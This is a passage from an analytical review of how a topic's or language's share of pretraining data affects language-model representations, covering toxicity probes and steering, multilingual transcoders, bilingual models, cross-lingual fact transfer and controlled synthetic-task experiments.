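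Overlap between features can be useful. In the network from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words tend to occur together. Toxic text often contains insults and mentions of particular groups of people, so a model could represent toxicity well even if its toxicity feature overlaps with the features for insults and those groups.

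### Probes on OLMo-1B

For the larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text was C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text was posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The added 5.6 billion tokens are about 22% of the largest total, so the 25% label is approximate. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture, 12 in all.

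They published head-by-head probe results for only the two extremes. The test texts came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, which people had rated for toxicity. For each of 8,960 statements, they recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Attention heads gather information from earlier positions in a text. The model they describe has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384. They trained a linear probe on each head with four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest.

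Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text (p = 0.0002), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference. Li and colleagues do not give a unit, but it must be percentage points, since a proportion cannot rise by 1.18. The average gain is therefore a little under one percentage point. They put more weight on the distribution's shape than on this gain, because the 4chan model had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

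The p-value and the interval are inconsistent. The interval's narrow width implies a standard error of about 0.13 points, so the average gain is about seven standard errors above zero. The usual calculation would then give a p-value of around one in a trillion. The paper does not name the statistical test, so the source of the mismatch is unclear.

A more serious problem is that both figures appear to treat heads as independent observations, even though the heads in one model developed together in a single run and read from the same stream of activations. Probing all 384 heads shows quite precisely that these two models differ, but not that 4chan text caused the difference. The sample size for that question is the number of training runs, which is only two per mixture. The paper does not compare average head accuracy between the two runs on the same mixture, which would give at least a rough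 seed baseline. Changing the seed alone could easily produce a difference of one percentage point.

Li and colleagues also looked for words that match the toxicity direction. They trained probes on each layer with another set of labeled comments, took the direction from the layer where the probes were most accurate, and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens whose readout vectors were closest to it. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. The C4 model's list includes "hate" and "fool", but also "lava" and "WorldCat". The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "nearby" and "helm". Both lists contain ordinary words for groups of people, such as "Gay" in the C4 list and "Jews" in the 4chan list, so the counts depend on what one considers toxic.

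This result may reflect the readout more than the activations. Insults are presumably much more common on 4chan than in C4, so if He and colleagues' account of the readout is right, the vectors for insults would be better trained in the 4chan model. Those vectors could then end up closer to the toxicity direction even if the model's representation of toxicity had not changed.

### Easier to read, but not necessarily less entangled

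Li and colleagues conclude that the toy result generalizes to OLMo-1B, but they measured entanglement only in the toy networks. In OLMo-1B, they measured how well a linear probe could read toxicity from each head. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the geometry of features and how well they can be recovered require separate tests. For example, two sparse features that share one dimension have the maximum entanglement of 1. Yet as the features become rarer, a nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each.

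Probe accuracy can also rise while the angles between features stay the same, for instance if the model responds more strongly to toxic text or if its activations are less noisy. The one-point gain could therefore reflect less entanglement or a stronger signal along a direction that overlaps with other features as much as before.

A direct test would be fairly easy. A researcher could train probes for toxicity and for several other properties, such as negative sentiment or the mention of an ethnic group, and compute the angles between them in all 12 models. Rotating a model's activations does not change these angles, so the results would be comparable across seeds. The set of properties would be incomplete, so the largest overlap found could be lower than the true entanglement. Even so, if the overlaps clearly fell as the share of toxic text rose from 0% to 25%, and by more than they vary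 between seeds, that would be much better evidence of a change in geometry than probe accuracy is.

### Steering at each share

The behavioral results are more striking. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which shifts activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text. They applied it to the 30 most suitable attention heads at three strengths and scored the text for toxicity from 0 to 100 with an automatic rating service. The prompts came from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences designed to draw out toxic completions. The table compares the models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher value means more damage to general language ability.

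| Steering | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10% model was more toxic than the C4 model, as expected, but with steering it was less toxic at every strength. Part of this advantage arises because the same nominal strength affects the 10% model more. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the C4 model. A fairer comparison uses settings with similar loss, such as medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the C4 model. In that comparison, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts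 (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearer under weak steering, where it had lower loss and was less toxic on both sets than the C4 model under medium steering.

These figures do not fit the original hypothesis very well. If toxicity overlapped less with other features in the 10% model, steering should have done less damage to that model's general ability. But weak steering did about the same damage to both models, and stronger steering did more damage to the 10% model. The balance between toxicity and damage still improved in most comparisons, so adding 4chan text evidently made the model respond better to steering, but less overlap is only one possible explanation.

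Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the C4 model's level. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, gave a similar curve. Toxicity scores on ToxiGen after this training were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 for shares from 0% to 20%. Scores after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers varied much less, staying between 37.5 and 39.3.

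Steering worked best on the 10% model, although it should have worked best at 25% if it depended only on entanglement and entanglement kept falling as the share rose. The simplest explanation is that models trained on more 4chan text mostly start out more toxic and so have more to suppress. The probe and steering results are also hard to connect, because the published head-by-head probe results cover the 25% model but not the 10% model.

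### Extra training, forum style and delay

The 25% model saw more toxic text than the C4 model, but it also trained on 5.6 billion more tokens, and the additional training alone could have improved its probe results. Li and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At equal numbers of training tokens, scores ranged only from 31.2% to 32.8% across the six mixtures. They did not repeat the probes at equal numbers of tokens, so they checked only general performance, not the representation of toxicity.

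*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the kind of control missing here. It removed all the toxic sentences from a small training corpus, about 3.4% of the total, and in a separate run removed the same number of nontoxic sentences. Performance fell by a similar amount in both runs, but social bias fell much more when the toxic sentences were removed, so the content of the removed text mattered as well as the amount. The experiment did not measure representations.

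The corresponding control for the 4chan experiment would be a model trained on 25.7 billion tokens of C4. A second useful control would add 5.6 billion tokens from a politer forum. Posts on 4chan are probably more conversational and contain more slang than most web pages, so a model could become better at reading informal hostility because it has seen more informal writing, whether toxic or not.

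Toxicity may also be a poor stand-in for a subject like biology. Filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxic behavior, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. Hostility is presumably easier to pick up from ordinary text, including many pages in C4. If so, the C4 model already had a reasonable representation of toxicity, which may be one reason the probes improved so little. Adding biology to a corpus that contained almost none could have a larger effect.

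None of this rules out the delay hypothesis. These models are early in training by current standards, and the C4 model might gain the missing point of probe accuracy if it trained for longer.

The existing runs would allow a first test of the strict delay hypothesis. The 5% mixture contains roughly one billion tokens of 4chan text. If the forum text was spread evenly, the 25% model had trained on the same amount after about 5 billion total tokens, a fifth of the way through its run. If the hypothesis is right, its probes at that point should resemble those of the finished 5% model, apart from the effects of training on much less C4. Li and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints for their MMLU comparison, so the same head probes could be run on those checkpoints without new pretraining.

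## Changing the mix of languages

Languages are convenient for testing the effect of corpus share. Most pages are in a single language, so the boundaries are clearer than those of biology or toxicity, and a developer can vary a language's share widely. Foroutan and colleagues, for instance, varied English from 0% to 100% of the data, though they measured only performance. Two studies from 2026 changed the languages in the training data and then examined the models' activations. Their results seem to conflict. In one, models organized their languages in much the same way whether English made up 20% or 90% of the data. In the other, learning a second language changed how models represented English concepts.

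### Five languages in four mixtures

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures that were 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English. They split the rest evenly among German, French, Arabic and Chinese, so Arabic's share ranged from 2.5% to 20%. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Each trained on about 3.55 billion tokens of web text, of which between 89 million and 710 million were Arabic. The smaller models had 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, and trained on simple stories translated into all five languages. The researchers also trained a 12-layer model without any English, giving each of the other languages 25%.

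All the models used one tokenizer, fitted to equal amounts of the five languages. It still used more tokens per word for Arabic (1.97 on average) than for English (1.53). With equal shares of tokens, a model is therefore trained on about 22% fewer Arabic words than English words.

### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Many neurons in an MLP are active at once, which makes its computation hard to follow. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that approximates the MLP's output from its input using only a few active features. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs its own input.

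*Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a cross-layer version, in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If h_ℓ is the input to the MLP at layer ℓ, the feature strengths at that layer are

z_ℓ = ReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

and the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer k is

m̂_k = Σ_(ℓ≤k) D_(ℓ→k) z_ℓ + c_k

Here E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, D_(ℓ→k) is the decoder matrix from layer ℓ to layer k, and b_ℓ and c_k are constants. Training reduces the squared difference between m̂_k and the real output, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Harrasse and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each model, with 24,576 features per layer in the 12-layer models. They sampled activations evenly across languages so that the dominant language would not take up most of the features.

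### The multilingual score

To find out which languages a feature serves, Harrasse and colleagues counted the sequences in each language that activated it at least once. If A_l is the count for language l, the fraction of the feature's activity in that language is p_l = A_l / Σ_j A_j. The multilingual score is the entropy of these fractions, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

score = −(Σ_l p_l ln p_l) / ln 5

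For a feature active only in French, p is 1 for French and 0 for the other languages. Since ln 1 = 0 and languages with p = 0 add nothing, the entropy and the score are both 0. For a feature equally active in all five languages, every p is 0.2. The entropy is then −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5, so the score is 1.

| English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
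| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. For example, a feature with its activity split equally between German and French gets a slightly lower score than one with 80% of its activity in English.

The researchers averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In all four 12-layer models, the average was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again toward the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. So the middle layers share features across languages at every mixture tested, and the sharing does not require English as a common language.

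The 4-layer models had similar scores in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues infer that the pattern requires a minimum model size. That is plausible, but the 4-layer models also trained on simpler text and fewer tokens (about 1.37 billion), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size or depth.

### Similar curves, different features

Two models with similar curves may have different features, because the score depends only on how a feature's activity is divided among languages, not on what the feature responds to. For example, one model could have separate features for tea and coffee while another has a single feature for hot drinks. If each of these features were equally active in all five languages, all three would score 1, and so would a feature for commas.

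Other results in the same paper suggest that the mixture did affect what the models could do with their features. Harrasse and colleagues gave the models the prompt "The opposite of 'men' is" in each language and traced which features contributed to the next word. They grouped related features by hand, and one group responded to men and women together. In the model trained on 90% English, this group was missing from the Arabic trace, and the model gave the wrong answer. The group appeared in Arabic traces when English was reduced to 50% of the training data.

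The tracing method discards features with little effect on the answer, so the right features may have been only weakly active when the model read Arabic, rather than missing. When the researchers strengthened this group of features and weakened another that copied the word "men", the model gave the correct answer in Arabic. They tried multipliers of up to 30 to find settings that worked, so the result shows that the features can produce the answer, but not that the model was close to using them.

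The Arabic result is also compatible with the delay hypothesis. The 90% model was trained on 89 million tokens of Arabic in total, an amount the 20% model reached an eighth of the way through its run. If the group was also missing from the 20% model's Arabic trace at that point, low exposure would be a good explanation, but the paper compares the mixtures only after training.

The paper does report one overall measure of how features change with share. Among features specific to other languages, the fraction also specific to English rises from about 77% when English makes up 20% of the training data to 84% when it makes up 90%. These figures don't fit the printed definition, which counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to both French and English only if exactly half of those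 sequences were in each language, so the overlap should be close to zero. Until someone explains the mismatch, the figures are best left out of the argument.

The study also has only one model per mixture at each size, so it has no seed baseline. Its transcoders may place some computations in the wrong layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known workings, that these transcoders can replace a long chain of steps with several short ones that give the same output. If that happened here, the study might be slightly wrong about the layers where languages come together.

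A crosscoder trained on the activations of all four 12-layer models would be a better way to compare their features. It could show whether features that are strong in Arabic at a 20% share are weak or absent at 2.5%.

### English with and without a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model relates concepts in English. They trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and 12 layers. Each bilingual model learned from equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. All the models used the same tokenizer and training recipe. The text came from collections suited to children, including conversations, children's books and subtitles.

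The researchers used 3,000 common English words to align each pair of models by Procrustes rotation. They then examined 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. They had chosen the contrasts before looking at the results. For each contrast i, they calculated the axis projection disagreement between models A and B:

D_i = (1/|C|) Σ_w |⟨x_w^A, u_i^A⟩ − ⟨x_w^B, u_i^B⟩|

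C is the set of concepts, and x_w is the vector for concept w. The vector u_i has length one and points from one end of the contrast to the other, for example from "white" to "red". The inner product ⟨x_w, u_i⟩ is therefore the concept's position along the contrast. If "wedding dress" were at 3 in one model and at 5 in the other, it would add 2 to the sum.

Mukherjee and colleagues averaged this over the contrasts and subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. A result of zero means that bilingual and English-only models differ no more than English-only models with different seeds do.

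A rotation turns the concepts and the contrasts together, so it should not change any of these positions, and the alignment words have no influence on the measure. The researchers obtained an average excess of 0.386 whether they fitted the rotation to token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to tokens before any context) or to later activations. These two results would have to agree, so their agreement does not test robustness, although the researchers present it as a check. Their test with a more flexible map, which can also stretch the space, is more informative and gave an average excess of 0.580.

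The study made four comparisons. Two matched the amount of English, and two matched the total amount of training. In each pair, one comparison used models trained on the same English documents, and the other used models whose English documents did not overlap. The last column below divides the median excess by the average disagreement between seeds.

| What the models have in common | English tokens, English-only model | English tokens, bilingual model | Median excess | Excess relative to seed baseline |
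|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 49 million | 49 million | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, separate documents | 49 million | 49 million | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 98 million | 49 million | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training, separate documents | 98 million | 49 million | 0.32 | 10% |

The bilingual models saw another 49 million tokens in their second language. All 32 comparisons, four for each added language, were above the seed baseline. The excess was close to zero for token embeddings and largest, on average, in the middle layers. The excess was present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps or about 16 million tokens, and at every later checkpoint, taken every 500 steps up to step 3,000.

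The 32 comparisons are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each baseline comes from only three pairs of English-only models. If those models happened to be unusually similar, every comparison that used the baseline would appear to show an excess. When the amount of English was matched, the median excess was no larger than the standard deviation among the seed pairs (0.18).

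The effect also seems to have little to do with culture, although most of the concepts and contrasts are cultural. The average excess was 0.483 for 100 common physical words, such as names of body parts, and 0.386 for the main set. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a general change in representation.

The paper also gives twelve examples in which the same concept moved toward opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. These individual movements could easily be noise, particularly since the examples were chosen because they show reversals. A typical concept's position differed by 2.26 or more between two English-only seeds, and each bilingual condition had only one seed.

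### Less English or more of something else?

A bilingual model can differ from an English-only model because it was trained on less English, on text in another language, or for longer. Matching the amount of English rules out the effect of less English but gives the bilingual model twice as much training. If total training is matched instead, the bilingual model gets half as much English.

The extra training could matter a good deal. The average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds was 2.26 after 1,500 steps and 3.20 after 3,000, perhaps because activation vectors grow longer during training. In the comparisons that matched the amount of English, the bilingual model had trained for 3,000 steps, but the baseline came from pairs of models trained for 1,500. Two English-only models with different seeds, one trained for 1,500 steps and the other for 3,000, might well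 differ by 2.42, which would reproduce the median excess of 0.16 without a second language. Mukherjee and colleagues scaled every vector to length one to test whether vector length explained the peak in the middle layers, and the peak remained. That test concerns the pattern across layers, so it doesn't show how much of the excess comes from longer training.

The comparisons that matched total training avoid this problem, and they show the larger excesses. They are reasonable evidence that replacing half of the English text with another language changes the positions of English concepts more than changing the seed does. They can't separate the effect of losing English from the effect of gaining the other language. Subtracting 0.16 from 0.53 doesn't isolate the effect of losing English, because the two figures have different baselines.

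Comparing English-only models after 1,500 and 3,000 steps, with different seeds, would measure the effect of more English training alone, and it might not require new models. Another useful control would replace the second language with something unrelated, such as program code, to test whether any other text has the same effect.

The models had also trained on only 49 to 98 million tokens, or at most about 0.3 tokens per parameter, whereas Harrasse and colleagues planned for 20 per parameter. Most features in Pythia only began to form at around 2 billion tokens. Pythia used far larger batches, so it reached that point at about step 1,000, and the models in *Double Trouble* had trained for more steps than that. It is hard to say whether tokens or steps are the better comparison, but either way, a difference that lasts for 98 million tokens might still disappear later. The checkpoints therefore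 provide little evidence against the delay hypothesis.

### How both results can be right

The studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because they measured different things. Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly features are shared across several languages within one model, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared the relative positions of English concepts between models.

Two models could each have a feature for weddings that is equally active in all five languages. The feature would have a multilingual score of 1 in both models, and their middle layers would look equally multilingual. But its direction could lie closer to "white" in one model and closer to "red" in the other. The multilingual score would miss this difference, while axis projection disagreement would detect it. The coarse organization of a model can therefore stay the same while the positions of individual concepts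 change.

This suggests that a developer who raises biology from 1% to 4% of the pretraining data would learn little about the effect from the model's general layout. Models trained at 1% and 4% would probably process biology in similar layers and might have most of their broad features in common. Any effect would more likely appear in the distances between biological concepts, and *Double Trouble* suggests that it could be small compared with the effect of the random seed.

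The models that Harrasse and colleagues released would allow a more direct test. A researcher could scale the activations to a common length, then measure the positions of English concepts in the 12-layer models trained on 20%, 50%, 70% and 90% English. If the positions shifted steadily as English's share increased, that would be better evidence than a comparison of two conditions. The researcher could do the same for Arabic, whose share starts at 2.5%, closer to the share of a typical small topic. Telling a trend from chance would require training models with more seeds.

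### Facts that stay in one language

Having shared features does not mean that a model can use what it learned in one language when it works in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this with 2,048 invented facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic, and inserted paraphrases of each fact about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the facts and fitted

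accuracy in English = α + β_E N_E + β_A N_A

where N_E and N_A are the numbers of exposures in English and Arabic. The ratio β_A/β_E gives the value of an Arabic exposure relative to an English one when the questions are in English. They did the same for questions in Arabic and averaged the two ratios.

In a model with 360 million parameters, average transfer between languages was 0.9%. By this estimate, a thousand exposures in one language helped the model in the other language about as much as nine exposures in that language. The 95% confidence interval runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true value could be zero. Transfer between English and Russian was 1.9%, and transfer in an English–Arabic model with 7 billion parameters was 5.9%.

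Mixing the languages more closely hardly helped. Gaber and colleagues replaced words with their translations in up to 60% of the documents, which raised the score to 2.2% at best. The invented names may have made the task harder, since the model had to learn that the Arabic and English spellings of a name referred to the same thing. But transfer was only 1.3% for another set of facts, about people with common names.

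To remove differences in grammar and vocabulary, they also trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens. The word "spice", for example, was one token in the first copy and an unrelated token in the second. Transfer was still indistinguishable from zero, even at 7 billion parameters.

The embeddings of the smaller model help to explain this. After correction for chance, the CKA between the two copies was 0.68, so the model had learned a similar arrangement of words for each. But the average cosine similarity between matching tokens was only 0.01, so the two arrangements lay in different directions. When Gaber and colleagues gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start of training, their cosine similarity at the end was 0.94 and transfer rose to 78.6%.

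This shows a limit of measures that ignore rotation. The same layers of a model process both languages, so it matters whether the languages are represented along the same directions. Two languages can have nearly the same internal geometry even if the model can't apply a fact learned in one to the other.

Merging the tokens of real languages helped somewhat. When the researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English translation but kept the Arabic word order, transfer rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. With a scrambled dictionary, transfer rose only to 3.0%, so most of the gain depended on the shared tokens having similar meanings. Most of the barrier remained, perhaps because of errors in the word-for-word translation or differences in grammar.

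These results concern recall of facts, but they make a topic's share of a multilingual corpus harder to define. A developer could double the amount of biology in the corpus by adding Arabic text and barely improve the model's recall of biological facts in English. It is probably best to count exposure to a topic separately for each language, at least when the languages use different scripts.

All of these bilingual models trained on equal amounts of the two languages, but the balance itself can matter. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 1.2 billion tokens of cloned English, which varied the share of each copy while keeping the total fixed. With a 50/50 split, the average cosine similarity between matching embeddings was 0.02, close to what Gaber and colleagues later found. With a 90/10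 split, it was 0.28, and later activations were also more similar across the copies. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that changing a share, with total training fixed, can change a representation.

The 90/10 split also affected performance, with the model predicting the rarer copy as well as a model trained on about twice as much of that copy alone. This advantage grew when Schäfer and colleagues doubled the length of training, whereas a simple delay should matter less over time. They suggest that a dominant language makes the model more likely to reuse the same internal mechanisms for the rarer one. In support of this, the weight updates from the two copies were much more alike under the 90/10 split (average cosine similarity of 0.53) than under the equal split (0.07).

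They did not find the same effect on representations with real languages. When they gave models English and French sentences that were translations of each other, the activations for the two languages were no more similar after imbalanced training than after balanced training. French still benefited from a lot of English in some of the shorter runs, but the benefit shrank or disappeared with longer training. Their explanation is that models this small, with at most about 300 million parameters, may rely heavily on surface patterns, which cloned languages share but English and French do not.

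## Controlled experiments with maps, commands and arithmetic

By cloning English, Schäfer and colleagues could vary a language's share of the training data while keeping grammar and meaning the same. Researchers can get similar control over a subject by generating all the text about it, and then changing what the model has to predict while keeping the amount of text fixed. In natural text, the amount and the prediction task usually change together. For example, adding exam questions to a corpus of biology papers raises the share of biology but also gives the model a new kind of problem to solve.

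### One map, seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities. The training data identifies each city by a random number and never includes its coordinates. It consists only of solved problems, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which the models process one character at a time. Park first trained separate models on each of the seven kinds of problem.

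| Task | What the model must work out | Arrangement of the cities in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Thin threads |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | A sheet |
| Perimeter | The length of a path around several cities | A sheet |
| Compass | The direction from one city to another | Separate clusters |
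| Inside | Whether a city lies in the region that others enclose | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross | No map |

To find out whether a model had worked out the map, Park recorded its activations at the last digit of each city's number and at the punctuation mark after it. Together these give a vector h of 256 numbers. A linear probe then estimates the city's east–west coordinate as x̂ = w · h + b, and a second probe does the same for north–south. Park fitted the probes on 3,250 cities, tested them on 1,250 others, and scored them by

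R² = 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average coordinate. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. R² approached 1 for every task except crossing, which the model failed to learn on its own. Since the city numbers are random, the models must have inferred the positions from the answers.

So six models contained nearly the same readable information but arranged it in visibly different ways. CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, even excluding crossing. Models trained on the same task with different seeds also varied considerably, but the general shapes in the table were fairly consistent across three seeds.

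In plots of six checkpoints, the arrangements barely changed after about 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving. The learning rate falls linearly in these runs and was still high at that point, so a low learning rate can't explain why the arrangements settled so early. Pythia's features, by contrast, were still turning slowly at the end of its run. If the plots are a fair guide, more training would not make the single-task models' arrangements converge. That supports the different-endpoint hypothesis for a change of task, but it is little evidence about a change in a topic's share, because every model trained only on cities.

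### Convergence through several tasks

Every run in the study used 42 million rows, split equally among its tasks. A model with two tasks trained on 21 million rows of each, and a model with all seven trained on six million rows of each. As the number of tasks rose from one to seven, each task's share of the data fell from 100% to 14%, but the whole corpus was still about cities.

Models trained on two tasks had much more similar representations than models trained on one, even when they had no task in common. CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations in Park's main comparison, and at least 0.89 between seeds of the same combination. So with two tasks, the choice of tasks mattered only slightly more than the seed. Park's explanation is that fewer representations work well for several tasks than for one. In the seven-task model, the world map was visible along the directions with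 the most variance, even without a probe.

Two things weaken the conclusion that task variety caused the convergence. First, the single-task models repeated their data more often. Park generated one million distinct rows per task, so a single-task model trained on the same million rows 42 times, while a two-task model trained on two million rows 21 times. A single-task model trained on two million distinct rows would be a useful control. Second, CKA is insensitive to low-variance directions, which may still differ from task to task.

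The crossing task shows most clearly that more data on a task doesn't always help a model learn it. A model trained on 42 million rows of crossing problems learned neither the task nor the map. When Park replaced half of those rows with any other task, the model learned both, presumably because the other task taught it where the cities were.

If large models behave similarly, a mixture with 4% biology could produce different representations depending on whether the added text is more of the same or requires the model to do something new. That is a big extrapolation from networks with six layers and 128 dimensions.

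### Cities added after pretraining

Park also invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on problems that included them. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in all the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

Combining tasks didn't solve this. Fine-tuning on distance and another task together generally worked less well than fine-tuning on the better of the two alone. Park then fitted a probe to 4,000 of the original cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning tasks included distance. Models trained only on distance also had the least in common with the other single-task models. Doubling the model's width did not remove the problem.

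When Atlantis was in the training data from the start, the probe located its cities as accurately as any others. Lack of exposure during fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. Fine-tuning on distances involved 30 passes over 100,000 problems with an Atlantis city, or three million in all. In pretraining, about 3.8% of randomly drawn distance problems would include one, or roughly 230,000 over six passes. But the pretrained model was also trained on Atlantis in the six other tasks and at a learning rate 30 times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

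### More distinct commands in the same amount of text

A second study keeps the task fixed and varies the data. SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a model must translate into a sequence of actions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, trained transformers 8, 12, 32 and 64 dimensions wide on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The total was always 100,000 examples, so a model with 4% coverage saw each of its commands 16 times as often as a model with 64% coverage. In the biology example, this is like changing the number of distinct biology documents and how often each recurs while keeping biology's share of the data fixed.

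The table gives accuracy on held-out commands.

| Coverage | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 8% | 46.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 16% | 76.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| 64% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Beyond 12 dimensions, extra width helped only at the lowest coverage, while wider coverage helped at every width.

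Lu and colleagues averaged each model's activations at a word such as "jump" over many commands to get one vector per concept, then measured the angles between these vectors. The vectors clustered by the words' roles in a command at low coverage and were spread more evenly in all directions at high coverage. Width also changed which concepts lay close together, but they describe no simple trend.

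These angles don't measure how much more the concepts overlap in one model than in another, and Lu and colleagues avoid comparing their overlap scores across models. The expected angle depends on the model's width: two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.29 in 8 dimensions and 0.10 in 64. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each model, and the main results use a single seed. The change with coverage is therefore suggestive, but there is no baseline for how much the angles vary between seeds.

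Within one model, the angles are more informative. For a command with n distinct concepts, whose vectors are a₁ to aₙ, Lu and colleagues define interference as

max over i of (1/n) Σ_(j≠i) |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

This is close to the entanglement measure from the Markov-chain experiment, but it covers only the concepts in one command. Models failed more often on commands with high interference. At 4% coverage and width 12, interference had a correlation of −0.28 with correct answers, compared with −0.11 for the concepts' average frequency and −0.14 for how often they occurred together. Interference was the best of the three predictors in 11 of 13 settings, so the angles contain information that simple counts of the training data do not.

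Some of that information depends on the seed. Lu and colleagues compared 75 models trained on identical data with different seeds, and used each model's angles to predict its own errors and those of the others. A model's own angles predicted its errors better than another model's angles did about 55% of the time. This is above chance, but it means that angles from another seed were nearly as useful. Most of what the angles predict probably comes from the shared data or the structure of the commands.

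### Supplying the geometry of numbers

Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, changed the representation directly and left the text alone. Trained language models often arrange numbers along a helix. For numbers up to 999, Hong and colleagues use a target F(x) with these coordinates:

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, together with x/1,000

Each T places the numbers around a circle. On the circle with T = 10, 47 and 57 share a point because they end in the same digit, and adding 3 moves a number three-tenths of the way around. The final coordinate stretches the circles into a helix. This representation makes addition easier because adding the same number always produces the same rotation around a given circle.

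They then added a term to the training loss:

total loss = language-modeling loss + 5 × average of (1 − CKA(H, F))

Here H is the table of activations for the numbers at one layer, and the average is over two layers. The extra term is low only if the numbers form a helix with each one in its proper place. This term applied only between 5% and 40% of the way through training.

The models had 53 million parameters and trained mainly on web text. In the scarce setting, each passage of about 500 tokens ended with one addition problem, so arithmetic made up 2% of the tokens. In a second setting, each passage had four problems, which raised the share to 7%. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over all of training.

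| Arithmetic share | Total tokens | Addition problems | Without the helix term | With the helix term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 million | 0.6 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 7% | 300 million | 2.3 million | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 2% | 1.2 billion | 2.3 million | 68.7% | 85.1% |

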